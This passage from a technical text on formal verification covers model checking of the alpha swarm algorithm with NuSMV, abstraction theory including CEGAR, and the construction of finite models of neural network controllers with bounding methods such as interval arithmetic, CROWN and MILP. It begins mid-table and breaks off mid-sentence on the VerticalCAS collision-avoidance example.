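| 2 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south |
| 3 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north |
| 4 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north |
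| 8 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north |

Robot 3 drives off and immediately loses contact. It turns round and returns to its starting cell, but the other two have moved on. From then on, it follows two rows behind robot 1 at the same speed. Neither robot 1 nor robot 2 turns back, because they are still in contact with each other and the threshold is one neighbour. At tick 8 the robots are in the same state as at tick 3, so the run can repeat forever.

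Nembrini had already described this flaw, and his later beta algorithm corrects it. The flaw occurs when the only link between a robot or group of robots and the rest of the swarm breaks, but the robots on the other side still have enough neighbours that none of them reacts. Finding it again with NuSMV is good evidence that the method can find real errors in such algorithms.

Dixon and colleagues then tried two obvious remedies. With a radio range of two cells, the property still failed for three robots on every grid they tried. It also failed when they raised α to 2, so that each robot needed both of the others in range. In one run, all three robots ended up driving north in coherence mode, each trying to rejoin the others, and none of them turned. Dixon and colleagues also ran ordinary simulations from the conditions in the counterexamples, without confining the robots to a small grid,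 and saw the same kind of failure each time.

Some counterexamples could be artefacts of the wrap-around grid, since a robot driving north eventually meets the swarm from the south. The researchers therefore considered only grids of at least 5×5 and proved that, under synchrony, a counterexample also works on every larger grid if the same moves on an infinite plane would put the robots in contact at exactly the same moments. The run in the table meets this condition, so a single search on 25 cells shows that three robots can fail on a grid of any larger size. The theorem does not extend the "true" verdicts for two robots to larger grids, because those verdicts depend on every run.

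### Measuring positions from one robot

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) made the same model much smaller in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*. Contact between robots depends only on their relative positions, and all places on a wrap-around grid are equivalent, so a swarm behaves the same way as a shifted or rotated copy of it. The original model stores all these copies as separate states.

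The new version uses one robot as the reference, always in cell (0,0) and facing north, and stores the positions and headings of the others relative to it. When the reference robot drives one cell north, all the others shift one cell south. When it turns east, the model rotates the others instead, so a robot that was heading east now counts as heading north. The modellers write this into the NuSMV input file themselves, so the model checker needs no changes.

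On an 8×8 grid, fixing one robot's cell and heading should make the model 64 × 4 = 256 times smaller. An additional two-valued variable for random turns reduces this factor to 128. The number of states that the robots can actually reach fell by very different amounts, as these measurements for three robots on an 8×8 grid show (in millions of reachable states):

| Concurrency mode | Original model | Original model with relative positions |
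|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | 68.1 | 0.5 |
| Non-strict turn taking | 48.4 | 0.7 |
| Strict turn taking | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The largest reduction is more than a hundredfold and the smallest about fivefold. Even so, the time to check strict turn taking for three robots on a 6×6 grid fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. As in the processor circuits of Burch and colleagues, the number of states was a poor guide to how hard the system was to check. The largest feasible grid for three robots grew from 8×8 to 16×16.

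With four robots on a 6×6 grid, even the relative model did not produce a verdict within the five-day limit. When Antuña and colleagues restricted the starting positions, NuSMV found a counterexample. This shows that the property also fails in the unrestricted model, because a failing run from a permitted start is a run of that model too. A "true" verdict would have applied only to the permitted starting positions. The original encoding could not finish even with the restriction.

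The savings also depend on the requirement. If the robots had to stay away from a fixed place, such as a fire exit, the model would need to store where that place is relative to the reference robot, and the number of states would grow again.

### One algorithm, several verdicts

Antuña and colleagues confirmed that the original model gave the same results with relative positions as with absolute ones. They then modelled the alpha algorithm from scratch, with an explicit mechanism for avoiding collisions and more variables. In this new model, NuSMV found the property true for two robots on a 5×5 grid under strict turn taking, a case in which Dixon and colleagues had found it false. Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to how the algorithm was meant to work, but they say that whether either model contains an error still needs to be investigated.

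Dixon and colleagues considered synchrony the most realistic mode, but Antuña and colleagues left it out because it lets two neighbouring robots swap cells, which real robots cannot do. Allowing swaps also produced the false proof of safety in the four-column corridor. Swaps are probably a less serious problem for this property than for collision avoidance, because the two robots are within radio range both before and after. But a real robot would have to swerve, which could send it somewhere the model does not cover.

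Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, built a third model and checked it with a different tool, MCMAS-P. Their robots move synchronously, all start in the same cell and never avoid each other, so several can share a cell. The property held for two robots and failed for three. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also proved that adding robots beyond the third cannot change the result, so in their model the property fails for every larger number of robots. Checking three robots took about 15 seconds, while checking five directly took 197 seconds and checking seven ran out of time.

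On the 5×5 grid, the verdicts compare as follows:

| Model | Concurrency mode | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2012 | synchrony | true | false |
| Original, 2012 | strict turn taking | false | false |
| Rewritten with more variables, 2015 | strict turn taking | true | false |
| Without collision avoidance, 2015 | synchrony | true | false |

Each NuSMV verdict is correct for its model, but the models differ. For two robots, changing who moves when is enough to reverse the verdict, and so is rewriting the same short set of rules while keeping strict turn taking. The statement "model checking proved that two robots always reconnect" therefore leaves out the assumptions that determine whether it is true.

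The result for three robots is more convincing because it does not depend on these choices. It is also easy to explain, since nothing makes two robots that are still in contact turn back for a third. However, all the models use a wrap-around grid with four headings, so they could all share an error caused by that simplification. The simulations are better evidence on this point because they did not confine the robots to a small grid.

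### Work since the grid models

These sizes date from 2012 and 2015, when the researchers used computers with 3 or 4 GB of memory. Current machines have much more capacity, but the number of joint states grows quickly with the number of robots. In the original encoding, each additional robot on a 6×6 grid multiplies it by 288. If the resources needed for checking grew in proportion, a computer with a hundred times the capacity could not handle even one more robot.

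Some later work on swarms therefore counts robots instead of following each one. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. Their model records how many robots are doing each of six activities, such as searching, picking up and avoiding an obstacle. One requirement was that no robot ever enters a zone in front of the fire exit, and another was that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time. The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and ran experiments with real robots.

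They took the numbers in their model from 1,000 simple simulations and 10 more detailed ones, each lasting 200 seconds with five robots. This ties the model closely to observed behaviour. PRISM examines every run of the model, but an event that never happened in the simulations cannot influence the model's probabilities. In contrast, NuSMV could find the lost third robot because the alpha algorithm's rules allowed that run, whether or not anyone had seen it.

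*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool built on nuXmv, automates the translation from controller to model. It works with behaviour trees, a graphical notation for planning and sequencing what a robot does. The user describes the tree in a small formal language and adds requirements in LTL or CTL. BehaVerify translates the description into a nuXmv model and can also generate a Python or Haskell program from it. The model and the program then come from the same description, which leaves less room for the differences in interpretation that led to conflicting models of the alpha algorithm. Assumptions about the environment and timing still need separate justification. Researchers have used the tool with several autonomous robots, and it accepts neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, which combine the hand-written structure with neural networks.

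## When a verdict on the finite model holds for the real system

NuSMV's verdicts on the alpha algorithm apply to robots that jump from square to square. Real robots can stop anywhere and turn by any angle, so a proof about the grid covers them only if the grid model includes everything they can do. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis, 2025) states this requirement in terms of trajectories: the abstraction's trajectories must include all those of the original system. An abstraction that meets this requirement is an over-approximation.

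A small example helps to make this precise. A robot drives along a passage three metres long, with its charger in the last metre. It starts somewhere in the first metre, and its controller moves it as follows:

| Position now (m) | Position at the next tick (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | unchanged |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 to 3 | unchanged |

The robot always drives to 1.2 m and stays there, so it never reaches the charger. We divide the passage into three one-metre cells called west, middle and east.

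### Matching every step

In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) give one cell an abstract step to another if at least one point in the first can step to a point in the second. This construction is called existential abstraction. In the passage, it gives steps from west to middle, from middle to itself, from middle to east and from east to itself. The step from middle to east comes from the points beyond 1.5 m, which the robot never visits.

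The general condition behind the construction is a simulation relation. Let H relate concrete states s to abstract states t. As Grumberg (2001) defines it in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, H is a simulation if three conditions hold:

- Whenever H relates s to t, the two states have the same labels.
- H relates every initial concrete state to some initial abstract state.
- Whenever H relates s to t and s has a step to s′, t has a step to some t′ such that H relates s′ to t′.

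In an existential abstraction, H relates each point to its own cell. The last condition then holds automatically. The condition on initial states also holds if every cell that contains an initial point counts as initial.

Abstract steps need no concrete counterpart, so adding steps to an abstraction never breaks the relation. Clarke, Grumberg and Long rely on this because the exact existential abstraction is often impractical to compute. They derive a coarser one from the program text by abstracting each basic operation separately. This coarser abstraction includes every step the relation requires and may include extra ones.

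### Why a proof carries over

Suppose H relates s to t, and t satisfies an ACTL formula f. Then s satisfies f as well, by induction on the structure of f:

- If f is a basic fact or the negation of one, it holds in s because s and t have the same labels.
- If f joins two formulas with "and" or "or", the argument applies to each part.
- If f begins with A, take any path s, s₁, s₂, … from s. Matching its steps one by one gives an abstract path t, t₁, t₂, … such that H relates sᵢ to tᵢ at every position. Since t satisfies f, this abstract path has the required subformulas at the required positions. By induction, the concrete path has them at the same positions. The choice of path was arbitrary, so s satisfies f.

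Every initial concrete state has an initial abstract partner, so a formula that is true of the abstraction is true of the concrete system. The argument does not depend on the number of states, so it also works if the concrete system has infinitely many. Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove the result for ACTL*, a larger logic that also contains every LTL formula.

An abstraction can discard most of the data and still show whether the real system is correct. Bryant had shown that BDDs cannot represent multiplication efficiently, and Clarke, Grumberg and Long found it impractical to check a 16-bit multiplier directly. They replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by m, and ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor greater than 1, and their product is 110,880, so the five remainders together determine a 16-bit result, which has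 only 65,536 possible values. The checks took just under 30 minutes. A multiplier that always reported an overflow would have passed them, so they excluded that case with a second abstraction, which kept only the number of bits in each value.

How much an abstraction shrinks a model depends on which variables it removes. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) removed variables from a model of voters, an election authority and someone trying to coerce the voters. With four voters and three candidates, one abstraction reduced 79 million states to 400,000, while another left the number almost unchanged. The researchers see no easy way to choose the variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system.

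### Cells that are partly bad

A cell can contain both safe and unsafe points, and it must be labelled bad if any point in it is bad. For example, two round robots one metre wide collide when their centres are less than 1 m apart. If the abstraction divides this distance into cells of 0.4 m, one cell runs from 0.8 to 1.2 m. If an engineer labelled this cell by its midpoint, it would count as safe, and the model checker could then prove AG not-bad for robots that overlap by 20 cm.

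For a goal, the rule is reversed, and a cell counts as home only if every point in it is home. The proof requires each basic fact or negated fact in the formula to hold throughout any cell labelled with it. A cell that straddles the edge of the charging area therefore counts as neither "home" nor "not home", and a formula that mentions both needs a separate label for each.

### Why AG EF home does not transfer

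In the abstraction of the passage, the robot can go from west to middle and from middle to east. If the east cell is home, every cell has a path home, so AG EF home is true. But the actual robot stops at 1.2 m and never reaches home. The abstract path joins two steps that never occur in the same run, arriving at 1.2 m and leaving from a point beyond 1.5 m.

An extra path like this can only make a formula about all paths harder to satisfy. For EF home, it may be the only path that makes the formula true. If the labels match exactly, the verdict in a cell has the following consequences for the points in it:

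| Formula | True in the cell | False in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| AG not-bad | true at every point | undecided |
| EF home | undecided | false at every point |
| AG EF home | undecided | undecided |

The second row can be useful for debugging, because if a cell has no abstract path home, the real system can't get home from any point in that cell. To prove that EF home holds, the model would need a stricter rule that allows a step from one cell to another only if every point in the first cell can move to the second.

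Clarke, Grumberg and Long recommend proving a stronger progress property, which here would be AG AF home. One of them adds in a footnote that the stronger property is what you really want anyway, because that author "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might".

Over-approximations often make AF formulas false even when they hold in the real system. A traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow satisfies AG AF red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", that state has a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstraction therefore contains a path that stays in "go" forever, so AG AF red is false on it. The same happens with any cell that a robot needs more than one tick to cross.

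### Bisimulation

All of CTL transfers if the matching works in both directions. H is then a bisimulation, so every abstract step from a cell must also be possible from every point in the cell. The middle cell of the passage fails this condition because the point at 1.2 m has no step to the east cell. Splitting the cell at 1.5 m fixes the problem, and AG EF home is then false in the new model, as it is in the real system.

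One could keep cutting cells until all the points in each cell agree about where they can go. With continuous dynamics, this may never end. Pappas (2003) gives a simple example in *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems for verification*:

dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.2x₂.

A point that follows these equations spirals outwards. The labels mark two segments of the horizontal axis, one from −4 to 0 and one from 0 to 4. Each half turn carries the point to the opposite side and multiplies its distance from the centre by about 1.87. A point that starts on a segment at distance 3 never crosses either segment again. From 2 it crosses once more, and from 1 twice more. Points nearer the centre cross more often, with no upper limit, so no finite set of cells can separate all the points whose futures differ.

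Some continuous systems do have finite bisimulations. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) shows that several classes reduce to purely discrete systems without losing any temporal-logic property. Pappas's examples include systems whose only continuous variables are clocks. Many of the richer classes require a variable to restart from a fixed set of values whenever its law of motion changes. A robot doesn't jump to a prescribed position when it begins to turn, so it rarely fits these classes. Even for finite programs, Clarke, Grumberg and Long found that requiring the abstraction to match the program exactly usually allowed very little simplification.

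Engineers can also design controllers to make a bisimulation possible. *A Framework for Multi-Robot Motion Planning from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Koo, Li and colleagues, 2012) gives each robot one controller for staying in its cell and one for moving to each neighbouring cell. Each movement controller must work from every point in the starting cell and keep the robot within the two cells. CTL verdicts about the cells then hold for the continuous motion too. There is no reason to expect this of a network trained without such a requirement.

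### When the answer is "false"

Suppose the last metre of the passage contains a staircase instead of a charger. The robot is safe because it stops at 1.2 m, but the three-cell abstraction allows the run west, middle, east, which violates AG not-bad. This counterexample is spurious because the real robot never completes that run. A "true" verdict on an ACTL formula proves that the formula holds for the real system, but a "false" verdict needs further investigation because the counterexample may be spurious.

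Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this investigation for finite systems. Their method, known as CEGAR, has four steps:

1. **Check.** The model checker tests the formula on the abstraction. If the formula is true, the proof is complete.
2. **Replay.** If it is false, the program follows the counterexample in the concrete system. It starts with all the initial states in the first cell, computes their next states and keeps those in the second cell, then continues in the same way. If any states remain at the end, the violation is real. In the passage, the replay goes from the first metre to the single point 1.2 m, and no step from there leads into the east cell.
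3. **Split.** The program divides the cell where the replay failed. It separates the points that the replay reached from those that do have the next step. Here, a cut at 1.5 m separates 1.2 m from the points that lead to the stairs.
4. **Repeat.** The program checks the refined abstraction. The robot now enters the western half of the middle cell and stays there, so AG not-bad is true.

It is not always obvious where best to split a cell. In an example by Clarke and colleagues, twelve numbered states form four cells of three, and the counterexample visits the cells in order. The replay reaches states 1 to 3, then 4 to 6, then only state 9, and then fails. The cut must separate state 9 from state 7, the only state in the third cell with a step into the fourth. State 8 has no such step and the replay doesn't reach it, so it could go on either side. When there are many states like state 8, finding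 the split that creates the fewest cells is NP-hard. Their program groups these states with the ones that have a step into the next cell, which may create more cells than necessary.

The researchers built the method into NuSMV and tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two symbolic model checkers without the method had failed on the same design. After three refinements, the modified NuSMV found a bug that nobody had noticed.

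CEGAR must eventually stop on a finite system because a cell with only one state cannot split further, but cells of real numbers can split forever. Counterexamples to AF formulas add another difficulty because they contain loops. Clarke and colleagues limit how many times the replay has to go round a loop, but the limit depends on the number of concrete states in the loop's smallest cell, so there is no limit if every cell contains infinitely many points.

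Replay also becomes less conclusive, because a program can usually compute only an over-approximation of where a set of continuous states goes. If the over-approximation misses the next cell in the counterexample, the counterexample must be spurious, but if it overlaps that cell, the counterexample may be real or spurious. A single concrete run that ends in a violation proves that the violation is real, which is why Bak and Tran's replays on the original ACAS Xu networks were valuable.

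### What happens between ticks

The simulation relation compares states only at the moments that the concrete system records. Suppose two robots, each one metre wide, drive straight at each other, each at 10 m/s, and the model records their positions every 0.2 seconds. They close 4 m per step. If their centres are 2 m apart at one step, they are 2 m apart again at the next, but on opposite sides of each other. Between those steps, they overlap for a tenth of a second. No recorded state is a collision, so AG not-bad is true, as it was in the four-column corridor.

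The robots overlap during 2 m of their approach and cover 4 m per tick, so the model misses the crash for half of all starting distances. Shorter intervals help only partly. A tick every 0.05 seconds would catch any head-on crash, but it could still miss a crash between robots on parallel paths 0.99 m apart, because they overlap for only about 0.014 seconds.

The proper fix is to compute every state the system can pass through during the interval, as well as those it can reach at the end. Let d be the distance between the robots' centres, negative once the robots have passed each other. They collide when d is between −1 and 1 m.

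| Cell at this tick | Values of d at the next tick | Values of d during the whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 m | 1 to 2 m | 1 to 6 m |
| 2 to 3 m | −2 to −1 m | −2 to 3 m |

In the second row, the range for the whole interval includes the collision zone, although neither end of the interval does. The abstraction therefore gets an extra step from this cell to a state labelled "bad". To preserve the simulation relation, the concrete system needs a matching label that records whether the robots have touched since the previous tick.

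A simpler fix is to enlarge the set of bad states to include every state in which the robots' centres are less than 3 m apart. No moment is more than 0.1 seconds from the nearest tick, and the distance between the centres can change by at most 2 m in that time. If the centres are at least 3 m apart at every tick, they are therefore always at least 1 m apart. This requires only a speed limit, but it would also reject two robots that pass safely in parallel lanes 2 m apart.

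The problem arises with neural controllers too. *Closing the Loop* (2026) models a network and its environment with a fixed time step and specifies the unsafe states separately for each step. A proof about such a model covers the time between steps only if the unsafe sets include a suitable margin.

### Disturbances and model error

Wind, worn wheels and inaccurate sensors can all make a robot miss the state that its equations predict. A common remedy is to add an unknown error e to the predicted next state and assume that e always lies in a fixed set. *Closing the Loop* includes a set of admissible perturbations in its definition of the system for this purpose. The abstraction must then include every step that any allowed error makes possible. If each robot's speed can be off by 0.5 m/s, two robots that are 5 to 6 m apart will be 0.8 to 2.2 m apart at the next tick, instead of 1 to 2 m as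 in the exact model, so the abstraction must add a step from the 5 to 6 m cell into the collision zone.

Sensor errors affect the robot's behavior through its controller. In the passage with the staircase, suppose the position reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m. At 1.2 m, the robot reads at most 1.4 m, so it still stays where it is and remains safe. But from 1.4 m it may now drive to the stairs, and the refined abstraction puts both points in the same cell. The proof therefore needs a cell boundary at 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m. With an error of up to 0.4 m, a robot at 1.2 m may read 1.6 m and drive to the stairs, so no choice of cells can prove it safe.

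Wide error bounds lead to more steps, including more spurious ones. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li, Liu and Ozay, 2015) attributes part of this to methods that use one formula to bound the motion everywhere in the state space. Its method computes the reachable states locally instead, which avoids some spurious steps. Smaller cells also help, but Delimpaltadakis notes that an accurate abstraction often becomes too large to compute.

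The theorem connects the abstraction with the concrete system, which is itself a set of equations, and only measurements can connect those equations with the hardware. Engineers can compare many predicted and observed movements and choose an error bound with a margin, but no finite number of tests proves that the bound will always hold. If a gust of wind pushes the error past the bound, the proof no longer applies.

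### A checklist for "true"

The model checker's "true" counts as a proof about the robots only under these conditions:

1. The formula speaks only of all paths and applies negation only to basic facts.
2. The cells cover every state that the team can reach, with an extra cell for runs that leave the modelled area.
3. Every cell that contains an initial state is an initial cell.
4. The facts that the formula relies on hold at every point of the cells that have them as labels, so a single bad point makes a cell bad.
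5. If any point in one cell can step to any point in another, the abstraction has that step. Doubtful steps stay in, and numerical rounding may only enlarge the computed sets. For a neural controller, this means bounding the network's outputs over the whole cell.
6. The steps allow every order in which the robots might act. For Dixon and colleagues, the order alone changed the verdict on two robots.
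7. Each step accounts for the whole interval between ticks.
8. Every concrete state has a next state, because the proof considers only infinite paths. A robot that has stopped repeats its state.
9. The model includes explicit bounds on disturbances, sensor errors, delays and errors in the equations, and measurements on the actual robots support these bounds.

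## Building a finite model from a neural network

A finite model needs the steps from every point in a cell, but running a trained network shows its action at only one. Verification programs therefore compute bounds, which are limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the cell. The finite model then takes four steps to build:

1. Divide the continuous states into cells, usually boxes, and add one cell for everything outside the modelled area.
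2. For each cell, compute bounds on the network's output that hold at every point in it.
3. Put the ranges of the state, the output and any disturbance into the equations of motion, and compute a region that contains every possible next state.
4. Draw a transition from the cell to every cell that this region touches.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this procedure to networks that choose from a short list of actions, so the bound on the output is a list of possible actions. For every cell and every action, a network verifier checks whether the network chooses that action at any point in the cell. The model allows the action unless the verifier proves that the network never chooses it there.

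Step 2 has to account for sensor errors. If a distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the bounds must cover the cell plus 0.2 m on each side.

### A robot that keeps its distance

One robot follows another along a straight path, and d is the gap between them in metres. At each tick, the leader widens the gap by some amount w between 0 and 1, and the follower closes it by u(d), the output of a network with a single neuron:

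d′ = d + w − u(d), with u(d) = ReLU(0.5d − 1).

A gap below 1 m is unsafe, and the robots may start with any gap from 1 to 10 m. The follower stands still when the gap d is at most 2 m. Beyond that, the distance u(d) it drives per tick grows with the gap. This controller is safe because d − u(d) equals d up to 2 m and 0.5d + 1 beyond that, so it never falls below 1 if d is at least 1. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so the question is whether a mechanical method reaches the same conclusion.

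Interval arithmetic, the simplest such method, pushes a range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the range's ends in order, multiplying by a negative weight swaps them, and ReLU replaces a negative end with zero. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

Suppose we start with two cells, [1, 5) and [5, 10]. For gaps from 1 to 5 m, 0.5d − 1 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so u lies between 0 and 1.5. The next gap then lies between 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 5 + 1 − 0 = 6. The model therefore gets a transition from [1, 5) to the bad cell, and AG not-bad fails.

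This crash is spurious. The value −0.5 comes from combining a gap of 1 m with an output of 1.5, which the network gives only when the gap is near 5 m. Interval arithmetic treats d and u as independent, although u depends on d.

Smaller cells reduce the error. If we split [1, 5) into three parts, the same arithmetic gives:

| Cell | Output u | Next gap | Cells touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | 0 | 1 to 3 | [1, 2), [2, 3), [3, 5) |
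| [2, 3) | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 4 | [1, 2), [2, 3), [3, 5) |
| [3, 5) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | all four |
| [5, 10] | 1.5 to 4 | 1 to 9.5 | all four |

No range goes below 1 or above 10, so this is a proof. The last column is all that a model checker needs:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  cell : {bad, c1, c2, c3, c5};
INIT
  cell != bad;
ASSIGN
  next(cell) := case
    cell = c1 : {c1, c2, c3};
    cell = c2 : {c1, c2, c3};
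    cell = c3 : {c1, c2, c3, c5};
    cell = c5 : {c1, c2, c3, c5};
    TRUE      : bad;
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG (cell != bad)
```

The listing contains no weights or real numbers, so NuSMV can check it like any hand-written model. However, splitting cells enlarges the model faster when the state has more variables. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number of cells in this example, but multiplies it by 8 with three state variables and by 64 with six.

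### Bounding the gap and the output together

Linear relaxation avoids some of this splitting by keeping the output as a function of the input. It places each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, as in the cell [1, 5). Such a neuron is "unstable", because its input can be negative or positive. The straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve lies above the curve, so

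ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 0.5).

Since z = 0.5d − 1, this means u(d) ≤ 0.375d − 0.375. We can now subtract before putting in any numbers:

d′ ≥ d − u(d) ≥ 0.625d + 0.375.

At d = 1 the right-hand side equals 1, and it grows with d. The original cell [1, 5) therefore has no transition to the bad cell, and the proof works with two cells.

To bound d′ from above, the method uses a line below the ReLU curve. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and it gives d′ ≤ 6 − 1.5α over the cell. The bound is 6 when α = 0, as in interval arithmetic, and 4.5 when α = 1, which is the best possible. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the result less precise.

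In a deep network, the errors of many such lines add up, and the bounds may still be too loose. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. *Closing the Loop* describes splitting either the cell, as we did above, or an unstable neuron. Splitting a neuron gives one case where its input is negative and one where it is positive, and the neuron is exactly linear in each.

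A neuron split helps only if the bounds make use of the case condition. In the case z ≤ 0, the follower stands still and d′ ≤ d + 1. Over the whole cell this gives a limit of 6, although the case covers only gaps up to 2 m. β-CROWN brings in the condition by subtracting a multiple of it. Because 0.5d − 1 is not positive in this case,

d + 1 ≤ d + 1 − β(0.5d − 1) for every β ≥ 0.

With β = 2, the d on the right cancels and the limit is 3, the correct value. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes both kinds of parameter together and handles many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

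### Exact answers and what they cost

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent a ReLU network without any approximation. It consists of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole values. For a neuron with input z between l and h, where l is negative and h positive, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. So a records whether the neuron is on. Given these inequalities and the equation for the next gap, a solver can look for the smallest d′ that satisfies all the constraints. For the cell [1, 5), it finds exactly 1.

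If the solver also allows fractional values of a, the upper limit on y becomes the straight line from the previous method. Linear relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that each neuron be either on or off.

That requirement is also why the computation can take so long. Fifty unstable neurons have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, on/off combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues note that splitting the input region can also take exponentially many verification calls in the worst case. Small cells make each problem easier because fewer neurons are unstable within them. For example, our neuron is always on in [3, 5), so it needs no whole-number variable there.

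*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) encodes the dynamics in the same mixed-integer program as the network, so the solver keeps track of how the state and the action depend on each other. Its method, OvertPoly, works only with ReLU activations.

Analysing the network and the dynamics separately loses less precision when the network chooses from a list of actions. Julian and Kochenderfer tried this on the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used 341,523 cells and found 344,127 possible pairs of cell and action, so the network's choice was known exactly in more than 99% of the cells.

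### Steps that stay in the same cell

The four-cell model is enough to prove safety, but not to prove that a large gap ever shrinks. The cell [5, 10] has a transition to itself, which makes AF gap-below-5 false, as in the traffic-light example. But the real follower always gets below 5 m within three ticks, because even if the leader pulls away as fast as it can, a gap of 10 m falls to at most 7 m, then 5.5 m, then 4.75 m.

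In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) remove such loops after a separate check. The program computes where the cell's points go, keeps the part of that region still inside the cell, and repeats the step on what is left. If nothing remains after some round, no run can stay in the cell forever. For [5, 10], joint bounds leave 5 to 7, then 5 to 5.5, then nothing. Plain intervals also end with nothing left, but they need eleven rounds.

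Deleting the loop is safe for formulas without the operator X, but it can produce a false proof of a formula that uses X. For example, the model without the loop satisfies AX gap-below-5 in the cell [5, 10], but a follower 10 m behind may still be 7 m behind at the next tick.

Peper and colleagues also compared boxes with polytopes, which are regions with slanted sides that fit the next states more closely. In one test, a vehicle with a hand-designed controller had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They divided its three-variable state space into 216,000 cells. Building the model took 9 seconds with boxes and 162 seconds with polytopes, but the checker verified only about 22% of the truly safe cells with either shape.

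When a further run removed the loops, the share rose from 20% to 40% with polytopes but hardly changed with boxes. The extra precision of polytopes therefore helped only after the loops were gone. Even then, the finite model could not show that most of the safe starting cells were safe.

### Why checking the centre of each cell is not enough

Running the network once at the centre of each cell, instead of computing the bounds, can produce a false proof because the network may behave quite differently elsewhere in the cell.

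Suppose training has left a narrow spike in the follower's network, so that u(4.3) = 4 while the output is unchanged at all gaps more than 0.1 m away. Three extra neurons are enough for this:

28.5 × [ReLU(d − 4.2) − 2 ReLU(d − 4.3) + ReLU(d − 4.4)].

The centre of [3, 5) is 4, where the output is still 1. If we assume that output for the whole cell, the next gap is between 2 and 5 m, which looks safe. The other centres look safe too, so a model checker would prove AG not-bad. But from a gap of 4.3 m, the next gap is 0.3 + w, and the robots come too close whenever w is below 0.7.

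Interval bounds on the new network are very loose in this cell, but they include the output 4, so the model has a transition to the bad cell. A single run from 4.3 m confirms that the violation is real.

Testing more points reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The gaps from which a crash is possible make up about 2.5% of the cell, so 100 random points would all miss them about 8% of the time. If the spike were a tenth as wide, all 100 would miss them about 78% of the time.

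Julian and Kochenderfer saw a mild case of this with the mountain car. They ran the network at 100 random points in each cell and compared the results with those of two network verifiers:

| Method | Actions found in all cells | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random points per cell | 344,126 | 173 seconds |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 seconds |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | about 16 hours |

Sampling was slower than ReluVal and missed one action that ReluVal found. Reluplex, an exact solver, reported three extra actions that occur just outside the cells, because it allowed a small numerical error. Extra actions like these don't invalidate a proof of safety, but a missing action can.

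Peper and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to sampling. For their vehicle, they drew about 19 million random states and concluded with 99% confidence that the transitions they had not seen accounted for less than 1% of the state space. This is weak for a safety proof, since 1% of the state space is as large as 2,160 of their cells. The sampled model contains no spurious transitions but may lack some real ones. It verified 27% of the safe cells, more than the models with boxes or polytopes.

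Evaluating one point per cell is sound if the controller gives the same action throughout the cell. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) evaluates a network at the centre of each cell, but only to suggest actions. It then searches for good actions near those suggestions and builds a new controller with one fixed action per cell. The guarantee applies to this new controller, which runs the system in place of the network.

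Rounding the network's inputs, as in Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu study, has the same effect without replacing the network. Each rounded input represents a whole cell, so running the network once gives its advice for that cell, whatever the network's size or architecture. Their proof covers an aircraft only if it does the same rounding in flight.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the four steps to VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS X. Every second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". The advisory depends on the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate, the time until the two aircraft are horizontally close, and the previous advisory. The other aircraft flies level. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft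 are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

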